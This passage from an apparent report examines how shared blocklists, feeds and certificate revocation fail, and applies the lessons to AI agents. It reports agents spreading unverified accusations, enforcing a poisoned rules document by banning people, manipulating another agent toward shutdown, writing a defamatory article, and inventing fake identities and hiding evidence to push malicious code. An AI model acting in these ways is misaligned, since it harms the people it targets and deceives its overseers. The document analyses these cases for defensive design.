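Ash emailed the accusation to everyone on its contact list and to others. It also tried to post it on Moltbook, but couldn't because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several recipients were asking the researcher about the message. Unlike Doug, Ash had seen nothing itself, and its only source was an account whose owner it hadn't verified. A publisher receiving Ash's report couldn't have known this unless the report stated where Ash got the information.

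A different test came closest to a poisoned blocklist. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, added a table of "banned members" with invented reasons such as violence. When the researcher asked Ash to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including one of the researchers. Ash had also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

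The same document produced something like staged evidence. It declared an "Agents' Security Test Day" on which Ash should try to get other agents to shut down, and Ash sent a manipulative email to an agent called Flux. If Flux had reported this, the report would have accurately described what Ash did without identifying who was behind it. A temporary listing might still have been justified, because Ash was a danger to other agents until someone removed the document, but a permanent listing would have punished Ash's owner for the researcher's attack.

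Agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to broadcast a fake system update that contained hidden instructions for other agents, and recognised the same trick in an image. The difference may be that the fake update came from a stranger, while Ash had accepted the constitution as its own rules. A feed is more like the constitution, since the operator has told the agent to act on it. An agent's ability to spot suspicious messages may therefore offer little protection against a poisoned feed.

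Agreement between agents could also be misleading. Someone emailed Doug and Mira claiming that a thief had taken over their owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, and Mira called their agreement "good redundancy". But both had relied on the owner's chat account, one of the accounts supposedly taken over. Their conclusion was correct, but a publisher that required two confirmations would have received two based on the same evidence.

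The researchers chose these individual cases because they were revealing, so the cases don't show how often agents spread false accusations. Ash used Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may be more careful about who is giving them orders.

### Two attempts to pressure software maintainers

Agents have also made accusations and invented supporters outside planned tests of those behaviours. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a person to take part in each contribution. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) recounts how the agent then researched Shambaugh and published an article that accused him of prejudice and included made-up details. Shambaugh thought it very likely that nobody had told the agent to do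 this. Its operator came forward only later.

Other agents could treat the article as a feed entry, even though it wasn't one. Shambaugh expected a person who found it to ask him about it or look up the original exchange. He wondered what an agent would do if an employer asked it to review his job application. An agent that searches the web to check a supplier may likewise find an accusation that another agent wrote and count it as independent support for the entry that prompted the search.

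The second incident occurred in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project, then created several fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. An agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

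The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't yet know how well the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. But nobody had told the agents to invent supporters, and an agent that can invent them to get its own code approved could also use them to get a competitor added to a blocklist.

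The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it safely in an isolated environment. Both could judge the code itself, no matter how many accounts vouched for it. A publisher can examine an accusation against an agent in the same way only if the reporter supplies a record of what happened. That is a good reason to require a record before publishing any instruction for other agents to block the accused one.

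## How one wrong entry reaches many agents

Even a publisher that demands a record of what happened will let some wrong entries through. The harm they do depends largely on how many agents act on them. Many purchasing agents may read a feed that falsely lists the sign-in supplier's agent, and other feeds may copy the listing. Agents that read no feed may notice that others are refusing the supplier and treat those refusals as evidence against it.

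### Ten thousand readers of one feed

Suppose 10,000 purchasing agents are considering the supplier, which is honest. If each agent judges it separately and has a 0.5% chance of wrongly refusing, about 50 agents will refuse. The number will almost always be between 30 and 70, and the chance that all 10,000 refuse is effectively zero. Now suppose they all rely on one feed that wrongly lists 0.5% of honest agents. There is a 0.5% chance that all 10,000 will refuse, and otherwise none will.

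The expected number of refusals is 50 either way, but the harm is very different. A supplier that loses 50 of its 10,000 customers earns slightly less that month, while one that loses all of them will probably close. In a market with 1,000 honest suppliers, each would lose about 50 customers if buyers made their errors separately. With the shared feed, about five suppliers would lose all their customers and the rest would lose none. Those five would then have no recent customers to vouch for them. Buyers would suffer too, because 10,000 companies would need another sign-in service on the same day, and the second-choice supplier might not have room for them. A mistaken certificate revocation can spread in the same way, since everyone who checks the certificate gets the same answer.

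Sharing a feed also has advantages. A true entry protects all 10,000 agents, and a single correction can fix a false entry everywhere. Operators can keep much of this benefit if they respond to a listing in different ways. If half the agents offered a listed supplier a trial with dummy accounts, the supplier would keep some business while the publisher investigated.

Using more feeds also helps. With ten feeds of 1,000 readers each, the chance that at least one wrongly lists the supplier rises to about 5%, but the supplier would then usually lose only a tenth of its customers. This works only if the feeds make their mistakes separately.

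### Abandoned lists that blocked all mail

Danish volunteers ran the Open Relay Database (ORDB), a DNSBL of mail servers that would forward messages for anyone, including spammers. It listed about 225,000 servers, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Open relay database ceases as spammers evolve* (2006). Spammers had changed their methods by 2006, and the volunteers closed the list on 18 December that year. They urged mail operators to remove ORDB from their settings immediately, in a notice that Groothuis (2006) reproduced in *ORDB.org shutting down*.

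Many mail server operators didn't remove the ORDB blocklist from their settings after it shut down. For 15 months their servers kept querying ORDB about every sender, got no response and accepted the mail. Then, on 25 March 2008, ORDB began to return every address as listed, and servers set to refuse mail from listed addresses rejected everything. *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses* (Siles, 2008) gives the example of a server rejecting a message from Gmail. *All inbound internet email blocked !HIPER!* is by an operator who had not known that ORDB had shut down and who found the cause by searching the web for the list's name.

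According to *Help, we're listed on ORDB!*, closed blocklists list every address, including those of senders nobody has accused of anything, to get rid of the queries that keep arriving. *Check your email servers* (Goldsmith, 2009) reported that a company had received the internet addresses once used by blackholes.us, a list that had closed about two years earlier. The company apparently tired of the queries and set up a server that answered "yes" to all of them, meaning that every address was listed. AHBL, a popular list for more than a decade, closed in 2014 and began listing every address soon afterwards.

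John Levine, who runs a small DNSBL, explains in CircleID's *When DNSBLs Go Bad* why mail server operators don't notice that a list has died. Most of them aren't mail experts. They ask friends which lists to use, enter them in the settings and forget about them unless something goes badly wrong. A dead list that lists nobody causes no obvious problem, because all the legitimate mail still arrives.

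Levine also found that some servers kept querying a misspelt version of his list's name. He tried responding very slowly, and then answered that every sender was listed, with a message blaming the rejection on "sheer incompetence". Several years later the queries were still arriving just as fast.

Lewis and Sergeant's guidelines forbid blocklist publishers from listing the whole internet when they shut down. They recommend giving at least a month of warnings and keeping the domain registered so no later owner can misuse it. Levine once agreed, but came to think that neglected mail systems had to be forced to change. His own experiment is evidence against this, since the most neglected servers didn't react at all. Listing the whole internet also makes maintained servers lose real mail until someone finds the cause.

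Levine's other proposal is better. By convention, a working DNSBL always lists the test address 127.0.0.2 and never lists 127.0.0.1, so a mail server could look up both once a week. If the list contains neither, it is probably dead, and if it contains both, it is probably listing every address. In either case, the server should stop using it.

A feed about agents could include the same kind of test, with one invented agent that it always lists and another that it never lists. The consuming agent's software would check both after every download. If either result was wrong, the software would stop using the feed and alert the operator, who might not otherwise learn that the protection was gone. The test catches only a complete failure. It would miss a single false entry, and an attacker who took over the feed would leave the test entries unchanged.

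Operators could also give each subscription an expiry date. If mail operators had needed to renew their ORDB subscriptions every six months, ORDB would have dropped out of their settings by June 2007, nine months before it began to list everyone. Expiry dates on individual entries would not have helped, because the false answers in 2008 were all new.

### A one-character mistake at Google

A feed can fail just as completely while its publisher still maintains it. On 31 January 2009 Google updated its list of dangerous websites and included "/" by mistake. Google explained that "/" "expands to all URLs" (InternetNews, *Google's Warning Message Sent by Mistake*), so every search result carried the warning "This site may harm your computer". Engineers restored the old file, and *Google confesses to human error* (Martin, 2009) reports that the problem lasted no more than about 40 minutes for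 any one user.

The mistake also overwhelmed the site where people went for help. The warning page linked to StopBadware.org, a non-profit that helped Google set its criteria. So many people followed the link that the site went offline, according to Dark Reading's *Google typo causes malware warning misfire*. A publisher of agent feeds should expect a similar surge, because if one bad update listed hundreds of suppliers, their complaints would all arrive within the same few hours.

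A cap on how much a feed may change at once could prevent this kind of error, but only if it limits how much an update can block. A cap on the number of new entries would have let Google's update through, because a single entry caused all the damage. A single SHIELD.md entry could likewise block every skill with the letter "a" in its name.

An operator should limit the effect of a wrong entry by testing each blocklist update before accepting it. Suppose a company's agents dealt with 200 suppliers last month. The software could check how many of those suppliers the update would block. If a normal update blocks one at most and the new one blocks 40, the software should keep the old version and ask a person to review the update.

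A cap on the number of entries helps against other failures. Lewis and Sergeant mention publishers that accidentally restored old listings, and detection software that malfunctioned badly. Either could add thousands of entries about suppliers this company has never used, which the test against past suppliers might miss. But the cap shouldn't delay removals, because Lewis and Sergeant advise publishers to delete all doubtful entries at once after such a mistake. A real wave of attacks could also exceed the cap, so the agent could hold any transaction that matches the new entries until someone has reviewed the update.

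Staged release means sending an update to a few readers first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Google staggered its update in 2009, but the faulty version reached everyone before it was fixed. Errors began between 6:27 and 6:40 a.m., depending on the user, and didn't start to disappear until 7:10. Staging works only if the publisher waits longer between stages than it takes to notice a mistake. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends trying every change on a small scale first, after an untested change to a setting disrupted YouTube for 13 minutes.

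A publisher with 10,000 readers might send a new block to 100 of them and wait a day. If the sign-in supplier was innocent, it would lose at most 100 customers before the publisher could correct the entry. But one wrong listing is much harder to notice than a warning on the whole web. The supplier would have to find out quickly which feed had caused the refusals, and the publisher would have to read its complaint that day. If the accusation was true, the other 9,900 agents would be unprotected in the meantime. The publisher could reduce that danger by immediately sending everyone an advisory that recommends holding back real passwords, and staging only the instruction to block.

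### Feeds that copy one another

Staged release and effect limits protect the readers of one feed, but other publishers may already have copied the entry. Securelist's *On the way to better testing* describes how the security company Kaspersky tested whether antivirus companies copy each other's detections. Kaspersky created 20 harmless files and added a false detection for ten of them to its own product. It then uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, which scans files with many companies' products and shares the results with those companies. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were also detecting the ten files. In an earlier test by a German computer magazine, Kaspersky flagged a harmless file at the magazine's request, and more than 20 scanners eventually flagged it too.

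The rival company ESET disputed what the test proved. In WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), its researchers pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one had labelled them "suspicious". Some products could have reached the same wrong result through their own overcautious rules. Kaspersky accepted this explanation for some cases, but it reported no results for the ten files without a false detection. Those results would have shown how many alarms arose without copying. "Up to 14" is also the highest count for any file, and the typical count may be far lower.

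The test is still good evidence that copying happens, but it doesn't show how common copying is. In *Cascading false positives*, a later joint statement on Securelist, a Kaspersky analyst and an ESET researcher treat the spread of false detections between companies as a major issue.

Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers often scanned huge collections of files without checking that each was malicious, so a product that correctly ignored a harmless file could look worse than rivals that flagged it. Publishers of agent feeds would face the same pressure if customers compared feeds by the number of agents they list.

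Copying is especially harmful when nobody records where an entry came from. Suppose feed A wrongly lists the sign-in supplier and feed B copies the entry. Readers may then count one accusation twice, and if A withdraws its entry, B's copy remains. A's reviewers might later see the supplier on B's list, mistake that for independent evidence and list the supplier again.

A copied entry should name its original publisher and keep its original identifier, as unchanged copies do in STIX. It should also keep the original expiry date. Otherwise each new copy could extend the listing, and a false entry might circulate for years after its publisher had forgotten it. These rules don't help if a publisher hides its copying, which it may do if it sells its list as original research.

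Publishers can also check new entries against a large collection of known harmless cases. Kaspersky's *Fighting false positives* (2012) describes testing each update against a store of clean software, a practice that dates to the early 1990s. VirusTotal (2015) asked large software developers to supply their own files. If a scanner flags one of these files, VirusTotal notifies the scanner's maker and labels the file when sharing it so that other companies can ignore the alarm.

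MISP's warning lists mostly protect well-known suppliers, and a similar collection for agents would do the same. A match should prompt a review but never rule out listing the agent, because agents, unlike files, can change.

### When refusals count as evidence

An agent can learn that others are avoiding a supplier without reading a feed, through a falling sales count, a reputation score or a message from another agent. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how rational decision-makers can all follow a mistake made by the first two.

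In their basic model, applied here to the sign-in supplier, agents decide one after another. The supplier is equally likely to be honest or malicious, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Each agent runs a private check that gives the right answer 75% of the time. It can see whether earlier agents bought or refused, but not what their checks found. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it chooses at random. Suppose the supplier is honest and the first two agents are unlucky:

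1. The first agent's check wrongly suggests that the supplier is malicious, so it refuses.
2. The second agent's check is wrong too, so it also refuses.
3. The third agent's check correctly suggests that the supplier is honest. That result is three times as likely for an honest supplier as for a malicious one. But two refusals in a row are 4.2 times as likely for a malicious supplier, even allowing for the chance that the second agent chose at random. Together they put the probability that the supplier is malicious at 58%, so the third agent refuses as well.
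4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have refused whatever its check had found, so the third refusal tells it nothing new. It is in the same position as the third agent and refuses too, as does every agent after it.

This is an information cascade, in which agents stop acting on their own findings, so their actions give other agents no new information. In this example, an honest supplier has a 19% chance of facing a cascade of refusals. A single agent relying on its own check would be wrong 25% of the time, so thousands of agents that watch each other do only slightly better. If they pooled the results of their checks, they would almost certainly get the right answer.

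Cascades can start even sooner when agents see little harm in a wrongful refusal. In the earlier example, the probability of harm was 15% after one listing, and the purchasing agent refused at anything above 9%. If each agent's own check is again right 75% of the time, a single refusal is enough to make every later agent refuse. An honest supplier wrongly listed has about a 31% chance that everyone eventually refuses it. If the agents couldn't see each other's decisions, each would have a 25% chance of refusing it.

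In theory, these cascades are easy to break because they are based on so little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when the result of an extra check occasionally becomes public. With no public results, agents settle on the right choice 81% of the time. An average of one public result per 1,000 agents raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. A publisher that investigated a supplier and released its findings could therefore reverse thousands of refusals. But agents in the model understand that the later refusals add no new evidence. A reputation score that counted every broken-off deal as a separate bad experience would make the cascade much harder to reverse.

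### Herding in experiments with AI agents

AI agents follow each other, though they don't reason exactly like the agents in the model. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents based on 13 language models recommend songs none of them had seen before. Each agent saw 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents decided without any information about the others. The rest were in 16 separate groups per model, each with 720 agents, and could see how many recommendations each song already had. Half of these groups also saw the songs sorted by popularity.

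The counts changed the results for every model. In the sorted lists, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents that had seen no counts did. Hashemi and colleagues compared this with a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download. Later choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of the 16 human groups. AI agents with sorted lists showed almost no such correction on average. More capable models generally herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

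Choosing songs differs from refusing suppliers because a song has no correct rating and an agent loses nothing by following the crowd. The people in the 2006 experiment also heard the music, while the agents read lyrics, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Each group of agents used only one model, whereas a real market would mix several. Still, the experiment with agents shows that they can turn a few early decisions into a lasting trend without exchanging messages.

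Agents can also be influenced by the number of others who made a decision, not just the proportion. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but did so far more often when 20 of 100 had. If agents respond to refusals similarly, a large supplier refused by 20 of its 100 customers would look worse to them than a small one refused by 2 of 10.

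A rule against reporting hearsay would stop refusals from multiplying. An agent could report only what happened in its own dealings with the supplier, and would have to attach a record. Publishers and reputation services should not count a refusal that was based on a feed or on other agents' refusals. One drawback is that a security researcher who learned of a theft from a victim could not report it directly, though the publisher could still treat the tip as a reason to contact the victim.

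Another option is to let early agents decide without seeing each other's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that this can lead to better decisions than a cascade. If the first 20 agents in the example relied only on their own checks, there is about a 1.4% chance that half or more of them would wrongly refuse an honest supplier. Later agents could then learn much more from the combined result. But about five of the 20 would buy from a malicious supplier, and some of them might have avoided it after a warning.

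### Who checks the feed

All these safeguards depend on someone noticing a failed test or reviewing a suspicious update. A company may have several agents that use the same feed, for example to choose, install and pay for software. Each could leave the checking to the others, much as mail operators assumed that ORDB still worked.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in teams of agents. In one task, either a single agent or a team built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model, and each programmer wrote one part of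 the software.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a detection rate for sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. Mythos Preview teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Less testing accounted for about a quarter of the gap and fewer attempted fixes for more than half, although these shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the behaviours to the analysis.

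The pattern was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the difference for only one model.

None of these agents used a blocklist, so the study doesn't show that agents trust an entry because others have accepted it. The agents also belonged to one cooperative team in which each was told to do a particular part of the work, unlike purchasing agents from 10,000 different companies. All five models came from Anthropic. The results are more relevant to a single company that divides work among several agents and makes none of them responsible for the feed.

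The remedies that Srinivasan and colleagues tested are useful for that company. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give the whole team a written safety specification and name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. A company could similarly make one agent or employee responsible for each feed, with the power to suspend it. That person or agent would also need information from outside the feed, such as complaints from refused suppliers, because a false entry looks the same to every agent that reads it.

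## What certificate revocation shows

Revocation has a firmer basis than a feed entry because the issuer withdraws only what it granted. But the history of website certificates shows that even a well-founded revocation can arrive late, reach the wrong parties or never arrive.

### What a certificate asserts, and who can withdraw it

When a browser opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. The signer is a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browser makers trust to check who controls a domain. DigiCert, for example, may give an applicant a random value and then look for it in the domain's DNS records. The CA asserts only that the key's holder controlled the domain when it checked, not that the holder is honest, so a thief can get a valid certificate for a domain they own.

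The certificate authority (CA) that issued a certificate can revoke it before it expires. Under the industry rules in *4.9.1.1 Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, the CA must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if the holder asks in writing or if the CA obtains evidence that the private key is no longer secret. Wilson (2024), in *Revocation Timelines*, cites a five-day limit for certificates issued in breach of the rules.

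CAs and browser makers write these rules together. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* (2024), the rules bind CAs only once software suppliers adopt and enforce them. Enforcement can be severe. In June 2024 Google announced that it was removing the CA Entrust from Chrome's list of trusted authorities. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that many of Entrust's failures were failures to revoke certificates on time. A stranger who reports the sign-in supplier's agent to an open database doesn't have a CA's authority or duties.

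A revoked certificate, like a revoked agent credential, is weak evidence of misconduct. Mozilla's *CRLite* reports that about half of all revocations have no stated reason and certificate authorities often use the reason codes ambiguously.

### How browsers find out

Browsers have used several methods to learn about revocations. The table compares them with certificates that expire too quickly to need revoking.

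| Method | Who learns which site a person visits | How long a revocation can take to arrive | If the service is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Nobody, though the CA sees the download | Until the next download | The browser can use its last copy until that expires |
| Online status check (OCSP) | The CA, and often anyone watching the network | Until a stored answer expires, sometimes days | Browsers have mostly continued without an answer |
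| Stapled OCSP answer | Nobody new | Until the attached answer expires | The website reuses its last answer until that expires |
| Set sent by the browser maker | Nobody | Half a day to a day, plus processing | The browser uses its last copy |
| Short-lived certificate | Nobody | It never arrives, but the certificate expires within days | Nothing to check, but the site fails if it can't renew |

A **revocation list** contains the serial numbers of one CA's revoked certificates. Mozilla counted about 3,000 active lists totaling 300 MB, far too much for every browser to download daily.

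The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser query the certificate authority (CA) about the status of a single certificate. These queries delayed each new connection in Firefox by a median of 100 milliseconds. They also revealed to the CA which site a person at a given IP address was visiting, and most were sent unencrypted.

**Stapling** removes the extra query. The website fetches a signed answer from the CA and attaches it to its own reply. But a thief with a stolen key runs a separate server, and can leave the answer out or attach an old favourable one until it expires. Some certificates carried a "Must-Staple" mark, which meant that browsers should refuse the connection if no answer was attached. According to Helme's *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, Let's Encrypt, a large free CA, would reject all requests for that mark from 7 May 2025.

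**Browser-pushed sets** put the information on the user's machine in advance. Chrome's version, CRLSets, held about 35,000 of four million revocations, roughly 1%, when Mozilla compared it with its own version, CRLite. CRLite covers every revoked certificate that appears in public certificate logs, updates every 12 hours, and needs about 300 kB of data a day, half the size of a CRLSet.

CRLite is so small because it stores a compact filter instead of a list. Such filters normally flag some valid certificates by mistake. Because the logs list the certificates that exist, Mozilla can find and correct these mistakes before it releases an update. A similar filter for agents' credentials would need an equally complete public register, or it would reject some agents whose credentials were still valid.

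The blog Insufficient Coffee (2020) reported that CRLite was faster than OCSP in about 99% of checks by users of a test version of Firefox. The tested design used too much data for general release, so Mozilla developed one that used less and turned it on for all desktop users in 2025. As CRLite's share of checks rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

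Use of OCSP has meanwhile declined. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, mainly for privacy reasons, after handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). The shutdown seems to have left a gap in revocation checking. A user told Mozilla that Firefox on desktop and Android was accepting a revoked Let's Encrypt certificate because new certificates no longer included an OCSP address. Mozilla has since been extending CRLite to Android.

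### Why browsers failed open

A browser that gets no answer when it checks a certificate's status can fail open and load the site, or fail closed and refuse. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) notes that one web page may draw on dozens of domains, each with its own certificate to check, and that slow answers lead either to long waits or to software that stops checking.

Failing open makes the revocation check nearly useless against the attacker it is meant to stop. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's connection to the real site. The attacker can then block the status query too, and a browser that gets no answer accepts the revoked certificate.

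Failing closed would have turned the CAs' own faults into outages for their customers. Let's Encrypt's incident reports give an idea of how often:

- In Let's Encrypt's *May 19, 2017* (2017), a change in how its servers read web addresses made many queries fail. Stored answers hid the fault for about 12 hours and then ran out abruptly.
- In Let's Encrypt's *July 17, 2017* (2017), an overloaded firewall left the service unable to answer new queries for 71 minutes.
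- In Let's Encrypt's *2018.08.23 OCSP Responder Incident* (2018), a settings change caused errors for 90% of the queries that reached its main servers, and took nearly two hours to reverse.
- In Let's Encrypt's *2020.06.08 Delegated OCSP Signer Expiration for Alternate Chains* (2020), staff failed to notice that a signing certificate had expired. About 2.9% of the software checking Let's Encrypt's intermediate certificates received answers signed with it.

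If all browsers had failed closed, each fault would have blocked people from websites that were working normally. At 340 billion queries a month, a failure rate of 0.01% would mean 34 million refusals a month.

The blocking threshold from the sign-in example helps explain the browsers' choice. Suppose one check in 1,000 fails because of an ordinary fault, and an attacker with a stolen key blocks one check in a million. Then only about one failed check in 1,000 conceals an attack. Refusing the connection is better only if an attack would do more than about 1,000 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is unlikely for a news site but may well be true for a system that holds every customer's password.

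A local copy of revocation data, such as CRLite, makes the choice less stark. The browser doesn't have to query a server when it connects, so to hide a revocation an attacker would have to start blocking the browser's updates before the revocation and keep blocking them. The browser maker only has to decide how old the copy can be.

### GlobalSign, 2016: a wrong answer that lingered

Failing open helps when a status service doesn't respond, but not when it returns a wrong status. In October 2016 the CA GlobalSign was tidying up the links between its root certificates, from which all its other certificates derive their authority. It revoked a certificate linking two roots and published the change in a revocation list on 7 October. The change caused no problems for nearly a week.

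On 13 October GlobalSign updated the database behind its OCSP service. According to a GlobalSign statement quoted in *Thousands of secure websites dubbed insecure due to cert error* (Dark Reading, 2016), the software treated the revocation of the link as also revoking all the intermediate certificates under the root. Those intermediates had signed the certificates of thousands of websites. Browsers that checked OCSP began to refuse the sites, and most gave users no way to proceed, according to *GlobalSign SSL certificate incorrectly showing "revoked"* (Mathews, 2016).

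GlobalSign removed the faulty data the same day, but the answers it had already sent out were valid for four days. Copies of those answers remained in content delivery networks and on people's computers, where many users lacked the knowledge or permission to delete them. Earlier visitors were therefore still locked out after new visitors began receiving correct answers.

The damage is hard to measure. Mathews described every site with a GlobalSign certificate as effectively offline, and a GlobalSign director could not say how many sites were affected. Fastly, which delivers websites for other companies, reports in *GlobalSign TLS certificate revocation errors* that only a small number of users received the wrong answers and that its traffic did not noticeably fall. Many browsers didn't check OCSP, which protected them from this mistake but also left them exposed to stolen keys.

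Websites could avoid the problem by switching to an intermediate certificate that the wrong answers didn't mention. Fastly offered its customers this option but couldn't switch them all automatically, because some had built apps that accepted only particular certificates. An agent's issuer could similarly replace a wrongly revoked credential at once. A thief who wanted a replacement would have to get it from the issuer that had just revoked the old credential.

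The software that reads revocations could also limit such damage by rechecking "revoked" answers more often than "valid" ones, for example every hour instead of once a day. It might also accept a reversal only if the new answer had a later signed date. Revocations are rare enough that the extra queries would add little load.

### DigiCert, 2024: a deadline that customers could not meet

GlobalSign accidentally revoked too much, but in July 2024 DigiCert had to revoke more than 80,000 certificates and could not do it in time. They had to be revoked because an underscore was missing in one of DigiCert's methods for checking who controls a domain. In that method, the customer adds a DNS record whose name contains a random value, and the rules require an underscore before the value. In *DigiCert*, the company's first incident report, Rowley traces the fault to a redesign that began in 2019.

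DigiCert told the public that the danger was a chance match between the random value and a real name, and that such a match was practically impossible. A critic replied in the discussion of the report that this misstated the risk. Some services let anyone create a subdomain but reserve names that begin with an underscore. Without the underscore, a stranger might have got a certificate for a domain the service owned.

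The 24-hour limit applied because the fault concerned control of domains. DigiCert identified 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. Its records didn't show which random values had lacked an underscore, so the list included some certificates DigiCert had checked properly. About 20 hours passed between the first public report and the notices to customers. DigiCert counted the 24 hours from when it completed the list, but critics thought the period had begun when DigiCert learned of the fault.

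One customer, the healthcare payments company Alegeus, went to court the next morning. According to the CA/Browser Forum's presentation *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), Alegeus argued that millions of people could lose access to their healthcare accounts, that the error was DigiCert's and that a week's delay would do little harm. The presentation objects that customers have to accept immediate revocation when the rules require it, and that the court had not seen all the contract documents. About 20 hours after Alegeus received its notice, the court temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates.

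The order covered 72 certificates, less than 0.1% of the total. Within an hour DigiCert extended the deadline for all customers to up to 120 hours, both because of the order and because operators of critical infrastructure had asked for more time. In a second incident report (Rowley, 2024), DigiCert explains that it first tried to separate exceptional cases from ordinary ones. Once it had allowed some exceptions, requests arrived faster than staff could assess them. It gave up sorting them and revoked the last of the web certificates on 3 August.

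Many customers never saw the warning, and some took the email for a phishing attempt. Most replaced certificates by hand, and even some with automated systems couldn't finish in a day. Google's Chrome team said it had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. So despite the strict rule, DigiCert still had to make a judgment about exceptions, and had to make it in a few hours without having collected the facts.

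One participant in the discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything before telling anyone. That would have left no time for a court order, but it would also have disrupted hospitals and telephone networks over a fault in DigiCert's own software. Ryan Dickson of the Chrome team made the better suggestion that a CA could check each domain by several independent methods, so that it might not have to revoke a certificate when one of them turned out to be flawed.

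The industry has since put more effort into preparation. Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking* (2025) reports that Mozilla's updated policy puts more pressure on CAs to revoke on time and prepare for mass revocations. DigiCert now runs unannounced drills in which staff have six hours to produce a list of affected certificates. An issuer of agents' credentials would need the same kind of drills and a way to deliver replacements before it withdrew the originals.

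### Shorter lifetimes

A certificate that expires soon depends less on revocation. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of web certificates from 398 days to 47. No member voted against the change, though five CAs abstained. According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, the maximum falls to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029.

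The main argument for shorter certificate lifetimes is that software enforces expiry far more reliably than revocation, since checking expiry requires only a clock. Shorter lifetimes also limit how long unreported errors last. For example, a company that sells its domain may still hold a certificate that lets it impersonate the new owner, and with a one-year certificate that danger can last for months.

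Some certificates are exempt from revocation. Entrust's *Short lived certificates finally approved* (2023) explains that from March 2026 the exemption covers certificates valid for at most seven days, because a revocation notice could take about that long to spread. In *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, Ristić (2026) advises website owners to fully automate renewal because nobody wants to replace certificates by hand every month.

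### Revoking what an agent may do

Many agents connect to websites through command-line tools and programming libraries, which have often ignored revocation altogether. A case from October 2026 shows the danger. The CA eMudhra had used eight private keys so small that anyone could guess them. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that gives their values, all whole numbers between 4 and 237. A stranger could have used six of the keys to create certificates that appeared valid for any website.

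Browser makers blocked the affected certificates quickly, and the CAs revoked them. But Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* warns that tools that come with Macs, including curl and git, could still accept these certificates until a later update. An agent using curl might have sent passwords to a fake copy of the sign-in supplier's site, even though its operator's browser would have refused to open the same page.

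Support is improving. In *crypto/x509*, thatnealpatel announced that the developers of the programming language Go had blocked the certificates in the language's own code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next* that curl refuses revoked certificates in version 26.10 of the Ubuntu operating system, and that the widely used OpenSSL library will follow in 27.04. An operator can test its own agents by pointing them at a site that deliberately uses a revoked certificate.

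Website certificates identify servers, so the sign-in supplier's agent would also need a credential showing that it may sell on the company's behalf, one that the supplier can withdraw. In 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, completed its Shared Signals Framework for sending notices of this kind of change. The service that manages an account sends signed messages to subscribed services, either immediately or when they next collect them. One standard message reports that a session has ended, and each recipient decides how to respond. Subscribers can request a test message, which would reveal a dead connection like the one that mail operators overlooked with ORDB.

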